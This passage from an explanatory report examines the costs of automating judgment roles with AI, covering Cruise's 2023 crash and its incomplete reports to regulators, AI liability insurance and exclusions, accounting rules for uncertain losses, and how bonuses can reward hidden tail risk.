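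Cruise sent the full video to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, that same day. But Cruise left the dragging out of its written report and out of another report ten days after the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise then withdrew its cars across the country. Its chief executive resigned, and in December it cut 24% of its jobs.

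The known costs have different causes:

| Cost | Amount | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement with the pedestrian | $8m to $12m | The crash |
| NHTSA fine | $1.5m | Incomplete reports |
| Federal criminal fine | $0.5m | False report |
| California utilities commission fine | $0.1m | Alleged cover-up |
| Lost permit and idle fleet | Unknown | Both the crash and its handling |
| GM's charge for ending robotaxi funding | $500m | Partly other business reasons |

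Mathews reports the settlement with the pedestrian, and Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports the fine in California. *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian crash* (2024) reports the NHTSA fine. The fines for how Cruise handled the crash total about $2.1m, far less than the settlement. Losing its permit did much more damage, because it stopped Cruise from running its business.

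Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" and blamed it on how Cruise handled the accident. That conclusion was convenient for its clients, Cruise and GM, because a company can replace its managers more easily than its technology. The lawyers interviewed no regulators and did not assess the cars' safety. The motor vehicles department said it suspended the permit both because the cars were unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. So the department might have suspended the permit even if Cruise had described the dragging at the first meeting.

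The investigation also found no proof that employees had meant to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2024).

GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. It cited an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand, though it had already cut spending after the crash (ABC News, *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle unit*). The more than $10bn GM had invested does not measure the cost of the failure, because GM spent the money before it decided to leave, some of the technology went into its driver-assistance systems, and the business might have failed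 anyway. GM also expected to save more than $1bn a year by leaving (Panday, 2024, *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development*).

The $500m charge, which GM (2025) reported with its annual results, is a little more useful. If the crash and its handling caused only a tenth of it, they cost GM $50m, more than four times the highest estimate of the settlement. But the tenth is a guess, and no public figure separates the failure from GM's other reasons for leaving.

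Waymo's driverless taxis kept running in the same city and have since driven many more miles, so Cruise's failure didn't put passengers off driverless cars altogether. Cruise's customers could switch to a competitor, and other firms could lose customers the same way after a failure.

### Another $20m per severe error

In the running example, each severe error costs the invented firm $20m, all of it legal liability. Suppose each one also costs it $20m in profit from lost business, whether the AI or a human reviewer makes the error. The AI's 0.15 extra severe errors a year then cost another $3m, which turns the $1.5m gain from automating into a $1.5m loss, before any capital charge.

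The result depends on how customers react to each kind of error:

| Lost business per human error | Lost business per AI error | Yearly gain from automating |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $1.5m |
| $20m | $10m | $1.0m |
| $20m | $20m | −$1.5m |
| $20m | $30m | −$4.0m |
| $0 | $20m | −$3.5m |

The research on algorithm aversion can't tell the firm which row applies.

Lost business is the least certain figure in the calculation. The firm can look up its saving and test its AI on forged applications, but a pilot can't show how much business a scandal would lose. Even after a failure, the firm couldn't measure the loss reliably. Suppose it is publicly traded and worth $1bn, and its share price typically moves 2% a day more or less than the overall market's movement would predict. Over three days, these ordinary fluctuations have a standard deviation of about 3.5%, or $35m, which is enough to hide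 a $20m loss. Averaging over 40 failures would reduce that to about $5.5m, but the firm would take 160 years to have that many.

Other companies' failures are a weak guide to the loss, because it depends on who is harmed, whether customers can easily leave, and what managers do in the first few days. The extra loss could be close to zero if a bad approval harms people who never deal with the firm, but an estimate of $20m could be far too low if the firm hides a failure that harms its own customers.

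The firm can still make a decision without knowing exactly how much business it would lose after an error. If human and AI errors lose it the same amount of business, full replacement saves money on average when that amount is below $10m per error. Having humans review the riskiest 5% of cases lets automation save money even at higher losses. Under the earlier assumptions, these reviews reduce the AI's severe errors to 0.175 a year, and automation still saves the firm $1.25m a year when each error costs $20m in liability and $20m in lost business.

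## Insurance: the price of passing the risk on and what stays with the firm

A firm that couldn't easily afford a $20m loss can pay an insurer a yearly premium to take on part of it, and can compare that premium with the saving from automation. The premium also gives the firm an outside estimate of a risk it can't estimate well itself, from a company that loses money if the estimate is too low.

### What goes into a premium

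An insurer has to pay the claims of an average year, hold money ready for much worse years, and run its business:

premium = expected claims + loading for the tail + expenses and profit

Expected claims are lower than the firm's expected loss because the firm bears part of each loss. The *deductible* is what the firm pays before the insurer pays anything, and the *limit* is the most the insurer will pay. The *retained loss* is the part that neither the insurer nor a contract partner pays.

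Suppose the invented firm buys cover with a $1m deductible and a $10m limit for each severe error. When an error costs $20m, the firm pays the first $1m, the insurer pays the next $10m, and the firm pays the last $9m. Suppose also that the premium is twice the expected claims, whether the AI or people make the decisions.

| Per year | Human reviewers | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost | $5.0m | $0.5m |
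| Premium | $2.0m | $5.0m |
| Expected retained loss | $1.0m | $2.5m |
| Total | $8.0m | $8.0m |

Automation adds $3.0m to the premium and $1.5m to the retained loss, which together cancel the $4.5m saving. The premium for the AI is $5 per approval, as much as the firm used to pay a person to decide the case. If the insurer charged 1.5 times expected claims instead of twice, automation would leave the firm $0.75m a year better off.

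If this firm were the insurer's only customer, the insurer would need $20m to pay claims for the AI's errors in 99.5% of years, which is $17.5m more than the expected claims. Holding that extra money would cost 8% a year, which accounts for $1.4m of the loading. The other $1.1m would go on expenses and profit.

An insurer with 100 such customers would need about $390m in total if their errors were unrelated. Holding the $140m above expected claims would cost it about $0.11m per customer instead of $1.4m. This saving is the main reason insurance can be cheaper than every firm keeping its own reserve. It disappears if all 100 customers use the same model and it fails for them at the same time.

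At the assumed price, the cover costs the firm $2.5m a year more than it pays out on average, and reduces the capital the firm must hold by $17.5m. That is a good deal only if capital costs the firm more than about 14% a year, though a small firm that can't raise $40m might still want it.

The policy's wording on related errors can matter more than its price, because many policies combine related errors into one claim. If the AI approves ten forged applications because of the same fault, the insurer pays $100m of the $200m loss if they are ten claims under the policy, but only $10m if they are one. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. The usual tests for whether errors are related, such as closeness in time and place, don't work well for software.

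Liability insurance also doesn't normally pay for lost customers. If each severe error costs the firm another $20m in lost business, as in the previous section, the firm bears all of it and automation loses $3m a year.

### Silent cover

*Silent cover* is insurance that doesn't mention AI losses and may therefore pay for them. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 came from silent cover. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers had the same problem with hacking about twenty years ago, when ordinary policies covered losses nobody had priced.

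Silent cover can be a bargain for a firm that automates. Suppose the invented firm replaces its reviewers and its insurer keeps charging the old $2.0m premium. The table compares this with two other ways of treating AI errors. The last column shows the gain relative to the $8.0m annual cost of insured human reviewers.

| Treatment of AI errors | Premium | Expected retained loss | Total cost with AI | Gain from automating |
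|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent cover, old premium | $2.0m | $2.5m | $5.0m | $3.0m |
| Express cover, twice expected claims | $5.0m | $2.5m | $8.0m | $0 |
| Exclusion, old premium | $2.0m | $5.0m | $7.5m | $0.5m |

Under silent cover, the insurer collects $2.0m and pays out $2.5m in an average year, so it subsidises the automation. A manager who looked only at the firm's insurance bill would conclude that replacing the reviewers had added no risk. The firm also can't be sure the insurer will pay, and Trout and colleagues expect legal battles over such policies.

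### The new exclusions

An *exclusion* is a clause that removes a kind of loss from a policy. Verisk's Insurance Services Office drafts the standard forms that most US general liability insurers build on. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes:

| Form | Losses from generative AI that it excludes |
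|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. Lyons expects disputes about what such exclusions cover. A badly adjusted AI camera, one of Lyons's examples, could pass a whole production run of defective parts. If the camera system only labels parts good or bad, it may not count as generative AI, but an insurer could argue that a label is a response. It is also unclear whether a loss arises from AI if a person approved the part after reading an AI's summary.

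These forms matter more to a parts manufacturer than to a lender, because a bad loan rarely injures anyone or damages property. A lender relies more on *errors and omissions* insurance, which covers claims over professional mistakes. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced a much broader "absolute" exclusion for these policies and for two other types of policy that protect directors and other people in positions of trust.

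According to Insurance Journal, Berkley's clause excludes the use or development of AI, the customer's own AI policies and procedures, and breaches of legal duties concerning AI. It also excludes a failure to identify content that someone else made with AI. A lender that keeps its human reviewers might therefore still have no cover when one of them accepts an AI-generated payslip.

### Filings and policies in force

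US insurers generally file new forms with state regulators before using them. Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion, but the insurer still has to add it to customers' policies, usually at renewal. The number of filings is therefore a poor measure of how many firms have lost cover.

Trout and colleagues report that Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own AI exclusions, and cite a regulatory approval rate of over 80% for such forms. But Joe Lam, who helped write the three Verisk forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected insurers to adopt some kind of AI exclusion quickly, but thought competition might hold some back because a policy with a broad exclusion is harder to sell.

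Later reports suggest wider use of exclusions but don't measure it. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a split market in which most insurers were still silent on AI. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

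Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it, and that most companies hadn't bought AI-specific policies. Her company wants to supply the evidence that insurers need to price AI, so she benefits if firms and insurers worry about the gap in cover. None of these reports gives the number of policies in force.

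John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, has also warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Evan Greenberg, who runs the insurer Chubb, thinks the industry can approach AI liability as it has approached earlier new risks (Hemenway, 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*).

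### Policies that expressly cover AI

*Affirmative cover* is insurance that expressly includes AI losses. Trout and colleagues describe two kinds. Some insurers add AI to an existing policy, such as one for cyberattacks, often with a lower limit for AI losses. Others sell separate policies, with limits of up to $50m, that can cover made-up answers, leaked data, copyright infringement and damage to reputation. Trout and colleagues call the current products expensive, in short supply and often narrow. A $50m limit would cover two of the invented firm's severe errors in full, but only a quarter of the loss from ten at once.

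Trout and colleagues want insurers to make cover depend on audits, regular testing and good logs. They also recommend excluding losses caused by a fault in the underlying model, since these could hit many customers at once. The exclusion makes sense for the insurer, but it would remove the cover that the invented firm needs most. The firm could claim if it had set the AI up badly, but not if the model itself accepted ten forged applications.

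These causes can also be hard to tell apart. An insurer might have to run the case again on the bare model, then check the firm's instructions, its training data and any documents the AI looked up. If the developer has replaced the model by then, rerunning the case may be impossible.

In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, over 90% of business leaders wanted cover for generative AI, and more than two thirds of them said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. In the running example, cover for the AI costs 150% more than cover for the human reviewers, so many of these firms might not buy it at that price.

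### Pricing each task from the agent's log

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes *trace-economic underwriting*, which sets a price for each task an AI agent does instead of one price for the product. A *trace* is the log of the agent's actions, such as the files it read and the commands it ran. The same action can be harmless at one customer and ruinous at another, so the method combines the trace with what the customer has at stake:

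- It sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or paying.
- It scores the action on how hard it is to undo, how much it affects, how uncertain it is, when it happens and how clearly the log would link it to a loss. The first score multiplies the others, so an action that only reads a file scores zero.
- It turns the scores into a probability of failure, then uses the customer's assets and the policy's deductible and limit to estimate the claim.

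The premium is

P = (1 + θ) × E[L] + λ × CVaR₉₅(L)

L is the claim and E[L] is its average. CVaR₉₅, the expected shortfall, is the average claim in the worst 5% of outcomes. θ adds a general margin, and λ sets how much the customer pays for the tail.

In the paper's worked example, an agent repairs some code that reads dates and then changes a live customer database without a trial run. Eight of its ten steps change nothing. The database change raises the estimated chance of failure from 6% to 23%, and the final estimate is 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. With θ at 0.05, λ at 0.3 and $50 for administration, the premium is

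1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 = $12,324

This is 1.9 times the expected loss, close to the multiple assumed for the invented firm. But the $18,327 average for the worst 5% of outcomes looks too low. If failures happen 22.1% of the time and cost $29,200 on average, the worst 5% must average at least $29,200, and the premium would be at least $15,586.

Few customers would pay $12,324 to insure this task when a human review of a coding task costs about $80 under the paper's assumptions. The method can also stop the agent before it changes the database. It may therefore be more useful for deciding which steps to check than for selling insurance.

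### How well trace pricing works

The paper's most striking result comes from a simulation of 25,000 synthetic tasks. A single price per product differed from the true expected loss by $17,700 on average, compared with $569 for trace pricing. However, the simulation generated the traces from each task's true failure rate plus a little noise, so they were bound to be informative. Real traces were much less informative. On 5,000 real logs from AI coding agents, the risk score ranked a failed task above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

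A second test used 1,000 real coding logs with assumed dollar losses. Pricing alone left the worst losses unchanged, since a premium only moves a loss to someone else. Reviewing a task whenever the expected reduction in claims exceeded the cost of review cut expected shortfall by 72%, to $3,069, and meant reviewing 18.8% of tasks. A simpler rule intervened on every deletion, database change or payment, which made up 25.7% of tasks, and left an expected shortfall of $5,018. Experts checked 300 of the method's labels and accepted 295 unchanged, but they were judging whether the labels made sense and had no real claims to compare them with.

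The paper also reports a simulation of whether premiums would cover an insurer's claims and administrative costs. With λ at 0.3, they did so in only 23.8% of simulated portfolios. Raising λ to 1.0 increased this to 79.8%, but the higher premiums cut the share of synthetic tasks worth insuring without extra controls from 78.7% to 51.5%. The simulated insurer had no capital and couldn't buy insurance itself, so a real one could survive on lower premiums.

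The formula, applied to a whole year of the invented firm's claims with λ at 0.3, gives premiums of about $7.4m for the AI and $4.3m for the human reviewers. Both premiums are well above twice expected claims, but the difference between them is again $3.0m. With λ at 1.0, the difference rises to $6.4m and the firm loses about $3.4m a year by automating.

The method needs a job with a fixed task and limited permissions, and most judgment roles fit that description. But in these roles it has a weakness that doesn't show up in coding tasks. When an AI approves a loan, it reads the file and records an approval, so the log looks much the same whether the payslip is real or forged. The insurer could charge more for larger loans but would learn little from the log about which approvals are wrong.

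### Whether insurers can cover AI agents

Trout and colleagues argue in a July 2026 paper that AI agents are insurable, and that insurers could offer cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if they cooperate. Trout works for an AI insurer that also maintains one of the safety standards the paper compares. The paper discloses this, and many of its other contributors work elsewhere.

They see some evidence that AI is becoming more reliable. From 2023 to 2025, their index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year while their index of usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. But the worst incidents are becoming more serious, going from a dispute over an airline refund to lawsuits over deaths.

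Another difficulty is *adverse selection*, in which customers who know they are risky buy the most insurance. If an insurer charges careful and careless lenders the same, the careful ones may leave, and the premium must then rise for the rest. Insurers also can't wait for years of claims data, because AI changes too quickly. Trout and colleagues would instead estimate how often each customer's system fails by testing it in realistic conditions, and how severe the failures are by having experts try to break it.

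This plan is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, but severe errors are too rare for it. Even with 10,000 test cases every quarter, the invented firm would need 300 years without a severe error to show, by the rule of three, that its rate is below 1 in 4 million. Testing with forged applications, as described earlier, is more promising.

The historical argument is stronger. In the United States, malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled confidential claims to find out what was going wrong, and insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted the resulting practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues say many people regard this work as a major cause, though medicine was also improving in other ways. Anaesthetics also changed slowly enough for old claims to remain useful, which may not be true of AI.

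### A simulated insurance market

In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulate what happens when firms can insure against AI losses. A small language model made decisions for 300 imaginary firms over 300 simulated days, including whether to use AI and whether to insure it. The losses came from 68,058 office tasks carried out by AI agents, such as updating records and cleaning up files. Fixed rules turned the agents' failures into dollar amounts. The researchers ran the simulation three times with insurance and three times without.

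| Average of three runs | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI at the end | 74.97% | 84.38% |
| Bankrupt firms | 4.33 | 1.33 |
| Total capital | $105.6m | $107.7m |

In the simulation, firms paid $7.8m in premiums and received $4.7m in claims, so premiums were about 1.7 times claims. The firms still ended with more capital because more of them used AI, which the simulation assumes raises productivity.

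The direction of these results is plausible, but it comes partly from the simulation's rules. Each simulated firm has a level of panic that rises after losses, especially uninsured ones, and is set to fall with insurance. The simulation also holds moral hazard and adverse selection constant, so it can't show whether insured firms become careless. By the end, 97% of the firms using AI had insurance, whereas Kenneally says most real companies haven't bought AI-specific policies.

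Higher AI adoption isn't always good, either. Accurately priced insurance should lead some firms to keep their human reviewers. The invented firm would do so if its insurer charged more than twice its expected claims.

### What a premium can tell the firm

Before it automates, the invented firm could ask insurers for two quotes, one for its human reviewers and one for the AI. The difference is a rough market price for the added risk, which the firm can compare with the $4.5m saving. It can't work out the error rate from the quote, because it doesn't know how much of the premium is loading, the amount charged above expected claims. A $5m premium could mean 0.25 severe errors a year if the premium is twice expected claims, or 0.125 if it is four times.

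An insurer can also lower the premium when a firm adds controls. Human review of the riskiest 5% of cases would reduce the AI's severe errors from 0.25 to 0.175 a year. If the insurer recognised this, the premium would fall by 30%, from $5.0m to $3.5m. The firm's total cost, including the reviews, would fall to $6.0m, and automation would save $2.0m a year. Insurers already make similar adjustments. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% after safety inspections, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security.

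Without such a discount, insurance can make the firm less careful (*moral hazard*). Suppose a policy paid everything above the $1m deductible and cost the same with or without the reviews. The reviews would cost the firm $250,000 a year and save it only $75,000 in deductibles, so it would stop them. With the $10m limit, the reviews save the firm $750,000 in retained losses and are worth keeping. The low limits that firms complain about therefore give them a reason to stay careful.

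Insurers should eventually know more about severe errors than any single customer. The invented firm needs 12 years to collect 12 million decisions, but 100 such firms would make that many in about six weeks. Combining their records helps only if the firms use the same model on similar cases and report what went wrong.

Insurers so far have few claims they can use to price errors by AI reviewers. Insurance Journal cites a study by the insurance broker Gallagher in which AI-related lawsuits rose 137% from 2024 to 2025. But the largest categories listed are patents, copyright, and privacy and similar personal harms, which are of little help in pricing the risk that an AI reviewer accepts a forged payslip.

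The estimate can also become outdated before the policy expires. Insurers usually set premiums for a year, so a premium based on tests of one model could apply to its replacement for most of that time, unless the policy requires new tests whenever the firm changes models.

Insurers also differ a lot in how well they choose customers and price their policies. Trout and colleagues compared the share of premiums that US cyber insurers paid out in claims. The gap between the best and worst quarter of insurers grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during a surge in ransomware attacks. The cheapest quote may come from the insurer that understands the risk least, and firms tend to choose cheap quotes. In the simulation by Yuan and colleagues, firms accepted only 3% of quotes with above-median premiums.

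Because the limit caps the insurer's payout, a premium for $10m of cover contains almost no information about losses above $11m. If every severe error costs exactly $20m, the insurer pays $10m per error. If the cost instead follows the earlier heavy-tailed distribution, with an infinite average and a minimum of $10m, the insurer expects to pay $9.95m per error. The premium would be almost the same, although a firm in the second case could face a bill for billions.

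The firm can learn more by asking for quotes at several limits. The extra premium for raising the limit from $10m to $50m reflects how insurers judge the risk of losses above $10m. If no insurer will offer more than $50m, the firm will bear any loss above that amount itself, so it should find out whether the reason is its own AI or a general shortage of cover.

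## Whether accounts, budgets and bonuses register rare losses

An insurance premium appears in a firm's accounts as soon as the firm pays it. If the invented firm automates without insurance, it keeps the risk, but its accounts may not show that risk until something goes wrong.

### One project in the published accounts

US companies account for uncertain losses under a rule called ASC 450. Companies in most other countries follow an international standard, IAS 37.

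Deloitte's *Loss Contingencies and Commitments*, a guide to the US rule, gives two conditions for recording such a loss. It must be probable that the firm had incurred the loss by the date of the accounts, and the firm must be able to estimate the amount reasonably well. An error that the AI might make next year fails the first condition, however good the estimate. The rule gives the example of a company with a fleet of vehicles, which may know roughly what its drivers' accidents will cost next year but can't record any of that cost until the accidents happen. Even insurers can't record a liability for hurricanes that haven't struck yet.

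The IFRS Foundation's *International Accounting Standard 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets* leads to the same result. A firm records a *provision*, a liability of uncertain timing or amount, only if a past event has left it with an obligation, it will probably have to pay, and it can estimate the amount reliably. In one of the standard's examples, the owner of a factory that will need smoke filters records nothing in advance, because it could still avoid the expense by running the factory differently. The invented firm could likewise avoid future AI errors by switching the AI off.

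The firm generally doesn't have to mention such errors in the notes to its accounts either. Under the decision tree in KPMG's *Contingencies, commitments and guarantees* (2025), a firm neither records nor discloses a loss if it is not reasonably possible that a liability already exists.

A severe error can stay out of the accounts long after it happens, because a firm records a liability for damages only once payment is probable. In the earlier liability example, the firm has a 40% chance of paying $45m in damages after a severe error, and a 50% chance once the victims sue. Neither is high enough to count as probable. The international standard defines "probable" as more than 50%. The US rule gives no number, but Deloitte puts the threshold at 70% or higher.

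| Stage | Loss in the published accounts |
|---|---|
| The AI replaces the reviewers | None, and running costs fall by $4.5m a year |
| The AI approves a forged application and nobody notices | None |
| The firm finds the error and has a 40% chance of paying damages | None, but a note describes the possible loss |
| The victims sue, and the firm has a 50% chance of losing | None, but a note describes the possible loss |
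| The firm's lawyers expect it to lose | The estimated damages |

At the third stage, the expected damages are $18m, but the firm reports the same profit as if the AI had made no mistake. If the case takes three years to reach the last stage, the firm will have reported $13.5m of savings by then.

The same project looks worse in the accounts of a firm that buys insurance. With the premiums assumed earlier, insuring the AI costs $3.0m a year more than insuring the human reviewers. In a year without a severe error, automation therefore raises an insured firm's profit by $1.5m and an uninsured firm's by $4.5m. The uninsured firm's gain is three times as large only because it kept the risk that the insured firm paid to pass on.

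US companies could once close this gap by charging themselves a notional premium each year and building up a reserve on paper. The accounting rule that banned this in 1975 also said that companies generally didn't need to disclose that they were uninsured. *FASB Statement No. 5*, an article about the rule, treats the lack of a disclosure requirement as an overreaction.

The ban was reasonable because managers who can record losses that haven't happened can build up a reserve in good years and release it in bad ones, which makes profits look steadier than they are. Recording a loss also doesn't set aside any cash, as Deloitte explains, so a firm with a $40m reserve on its books could still be unable to pay a $20m claim.

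Loans are an important exception, because US lenders must record the losses they expect on a loan even if default isn't yet probable. If the invented firm is a lender and its AI approves riskier borrowers, some of the cost should appear early. But lenders base these estimates partly on the performance of past loans, which human reviewers approved. The exception also covers only money that borrowers fail to repay, not the cost of a lawsuit over a bad approval.

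The board that sets the international standard was still discussing revisions on 18 November 2026 (IFRS Foundation, 2026), but these are unlikely to help. The proposals would make firms record some costs earlier, but slides from the IFRS Foundation show that they would still require a past event.

### Charging the project for its risk

A firm can keep its internal accounts however it likes. Banks have long had to compare departments that take very different risks. A department that lends to shaky businesses earns more interest than one that lends to safe ones, and in a good year it looks better run. In the 1970s the New York bank Bankers Trust developed a measure that corrects for this, the *risk-adjusted return on capital*:

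risk-adjusted return = (income − running costs − expected loss) ÷ capital held for larger losses

The bank then compares the result with its cost of capital. The risky loans are worth making only if they earn more than that, net of expected defaults.

For the invented firm, the income is the $4.5m saving and the extra expected loss is $3.0m, which leaves $1.5m. If errors are independent, the AI requires $17m more capital than the human reviewers did, so the return is 8.8%, slightly above the 8% cost of capital. If errors come ten at a time, the extra capital is $177m and the return drops to 0.8%. A manager who saw only the saving could not tell these two projects apart.

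The firm could do this by charging each project a yearly fee and paying for severe errors from a central fund. The fee would be $2.0m with human reviewers and $5.0m with the AI. The project's reported gain would then be $1.5m a year before the capital charge, whether or not a severe error occurred. The fund would need capital because the AI has a 22% chance of making a $20m error in the first year, when the fund holds only $5.0m.

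The fee is only as accurate as the error rate used to set it, and the people who know most about the AI are often those who want the project approved. If they report one severe error in 8 million decisions when the true rate is one in 4 million, the extra fee falls from $3.0m a year to $0.5m. The firm's pilot of 300,000 decisions would rarely expose this, because the chance of it containing no severe errors is 93% at the true rate and 96% at the reported one.

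Someone who gains nothing from the project should therefore set the rate. An insurer's quote is a useful check, since the insurer loses money if its quote is too low. The charge can still be badly wrong. Many banks used risk-adjusted measures before the 2008 financial crisis and still held far too little capital for the losses that followed.

### Bonuses for hidden risks

A firm may leave out this charge because nobody has thought of it. The manager responsible may also be better off without it.

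Rajan, then head of research at the International Monetary Fund, described this problem among investment managers in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005). Fund managers earn more when their returns beat those of similar funds, and more again when good returns attract new investors. Poor returns reduce their pay by less, because dissatisfied investors are slow to leave.

Investors know that extra return usually comes with extra risk, so a manager gains most from taking risks that investors can't see. Rajan argued that tail risks are the easiest to hide from people who read periodic reports, because these risks pay well most of the time and only rarely cause a severe loss.

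For example, a manager who sells guarantees against a company's default collects fees every year and pays out a large sum only if the company fails. Until then, the fees look like the result of skill. It would take many years to tell whether they are, far longer than the period that determines the manager's pay.

Rajan also pointed to hedge funds that bet on small differences between bond prices. Their average return in the worst month from 1990 to 1997 was a loss of 2.58%. They lost 6.45% in September 1998 and 6.09% in October. Anyone judging the risk from the earlier eight years would have expected a worst month less than half as bad as that September. In 2008 the US government had to rescue the insurer AIG, which had sold the kind of guarantees Rajan described to cover mortgage investments.

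Automating a judgment role produces a similar pattern. At 0.25 severe errors a year, the invented firm has a 47% chance of going three years without one, while it reports $13.5m of savings. Three clean years are weak evidence of how safe the AI is, because a system ten times safer would have a 93% chance of the same record, only about twice as high.

Suppose the manager's bonus is 2% of the reported saving, or $90,000 a year, and stops for good after a severe error. Over three years the manager can expect to collect about $167,000, and never has to pay any of it back. The expected bonus is the same whether an error costs the firm $20m or $200m. If errors take more than three years to discover, the manager collects the full $270,000.

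If 100 managers at different firms run identical projects, about 47 will have a perfect record after three years. Even if everyone is honest, their firms will probably promote some of them and ask them to automate other work.

Rajan's second concern was herding. Fund managers buy what their rivals buy, because investors forgive a loss that everyone suffers. Similarly, a manager who keeps 40 human reviewers after competitors have automated looks expensive every year, while one who automates can excuse a failure by pointing out that everyone else failed too. Firms are also more likely to fail together if many of them use the same AI model.

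The comparison with fund managers is limited because Rajan's evidence comes from finance, where managers choose among many investments and their pay depends heavily on yearly returns. The head of a claims department usually earns a much smaller bonus and may be blamed for a disaster long after leaving. Rajan also described a general tendency and did not measure how many managers take hidden risks.

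One remedy is to base the bonus on the gain after the risk charges. A 2% bonus on $1.5m would be $30,000 a year. If the capital charge for independent errors were deducted first, the bonus would be only $2,800, and the manager would have little reason to push for a project that barely benefits the firm.

The firm could also hold the bonus back for three years and cancel it after a severe error. This gives the manager a stake in the loss, but whether the manager keeps the bonus depends mostly on luck. The AI has a 53% chance of making at least one severe error in that time, compared with 26% for the human reviewers. Many managers would lose their bonus after a sensible decision, and cautious ones might reject worthwhile projects.

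### When the firm itself gains from the risk

In Rajan's account, managers take risks that their investors would reject if they knew about them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a problem that remains even if managers serve their owners perfectly.

Catalini and colleagues argue that the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and AI systems learn more. The cost of checking the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on the time of people with enough experience to recognise a mistake. Tasks therefore accumulate in what they call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where AI can do the work cheaply but people can't afford to check it.

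A firm can profit from leaving the work unchecked when it keeps the whole saving but other people bear part of the rare, large losses. Competition adds to the pressure to skip checks, because a firm that pays for them has higher costs than one that doesn't.

The invented firm illustrates both problems. As in the liability example, each severe error does $60m of harm, of which the firm pays $20m.

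| Whose costs count | Yearly cost of the extra errors | Yearly gain from automating |
|---|---|---|
| The manager, with a bonus based on savings | $0 | $4.5m |
| The firm | $3.0m | $1.5m |
| Everyone | $9.0m | −$4.5m |

Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms pay for the harm they now pass on to others. But even if the firm had to pay the full $60m, the manager in the first row would still earn a bonus on a $4.5m saving. Stricter liability changes the manager's decision only if the firm also charges the project for the risk.

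The theory may be too pessimistic about checking, because it treats human time as a hard limit and a firm doesn't have to check every case. For the invented firm, reviewing only the riskiest 5% of cases was well worth the money. The theory is more convincing where nobody can tell in advance which cases are risky.

Catalini and colleagues also discuss work that employees secretly automate, citing Mollick's earlier work on "secret cyborgs", who use AI to produce more and hide it from their managers. A loan officer who quietly pastes applications into a chatbot creates the same risk as an official project, but the firm would still record every decision as human, and it can't charge for or insure a risk it doesn't know about.

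### How people judge rare losses

Even with good accounts and well-designed bonuses, someone still has to weigh a small chance of a very large loss. Research on managers suggests that they rarely do this by multiplying the probability of the loss by its size.

March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, compared the standard theory of risky decisions with how executives described their own decisions. Their evidence included Shapira's interviews with 50 American and Israeli executives, about 80% of whom thought of risk only in terms of bad outcomes. March and Shapira concluded that managers are "quite insensitive" to estimates of probability and pay close attention to performance targets. Managers also sharply distinguished taking risks, which they considered part of the job, from gambling.

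A manager who thinks this way might react much the same way to a possible $20m loss whether it is expected once in four years or once in 40. The budget target may matter more. If the department is $4m over budget, a project that saves $4.5m brings it back under budget this year.

Insensitivity to probability can also make managers too cautious. Shapira's *Risk Taking*, a book based on a survey of 700 managers, reports that executives imagine scenarios instead of estimating probabilities, and that the need to avoid especially dangerous results strongly influences them. Someone who can vividly picture the AI approving a disastrous loan might keep the human reviewers even where they make more severe errors than the AI. The research is old and relies largely on what managers say about their decisions.

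Whether people overweight or underweight rare events depends partly on how they learn about them. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) tested this in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. Some students read the odds of two options. Others had to learn the odds by pressing buttons to see sample outcomes, as often as they liked, before making one choice that counted.

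In one problem, students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned from experience.

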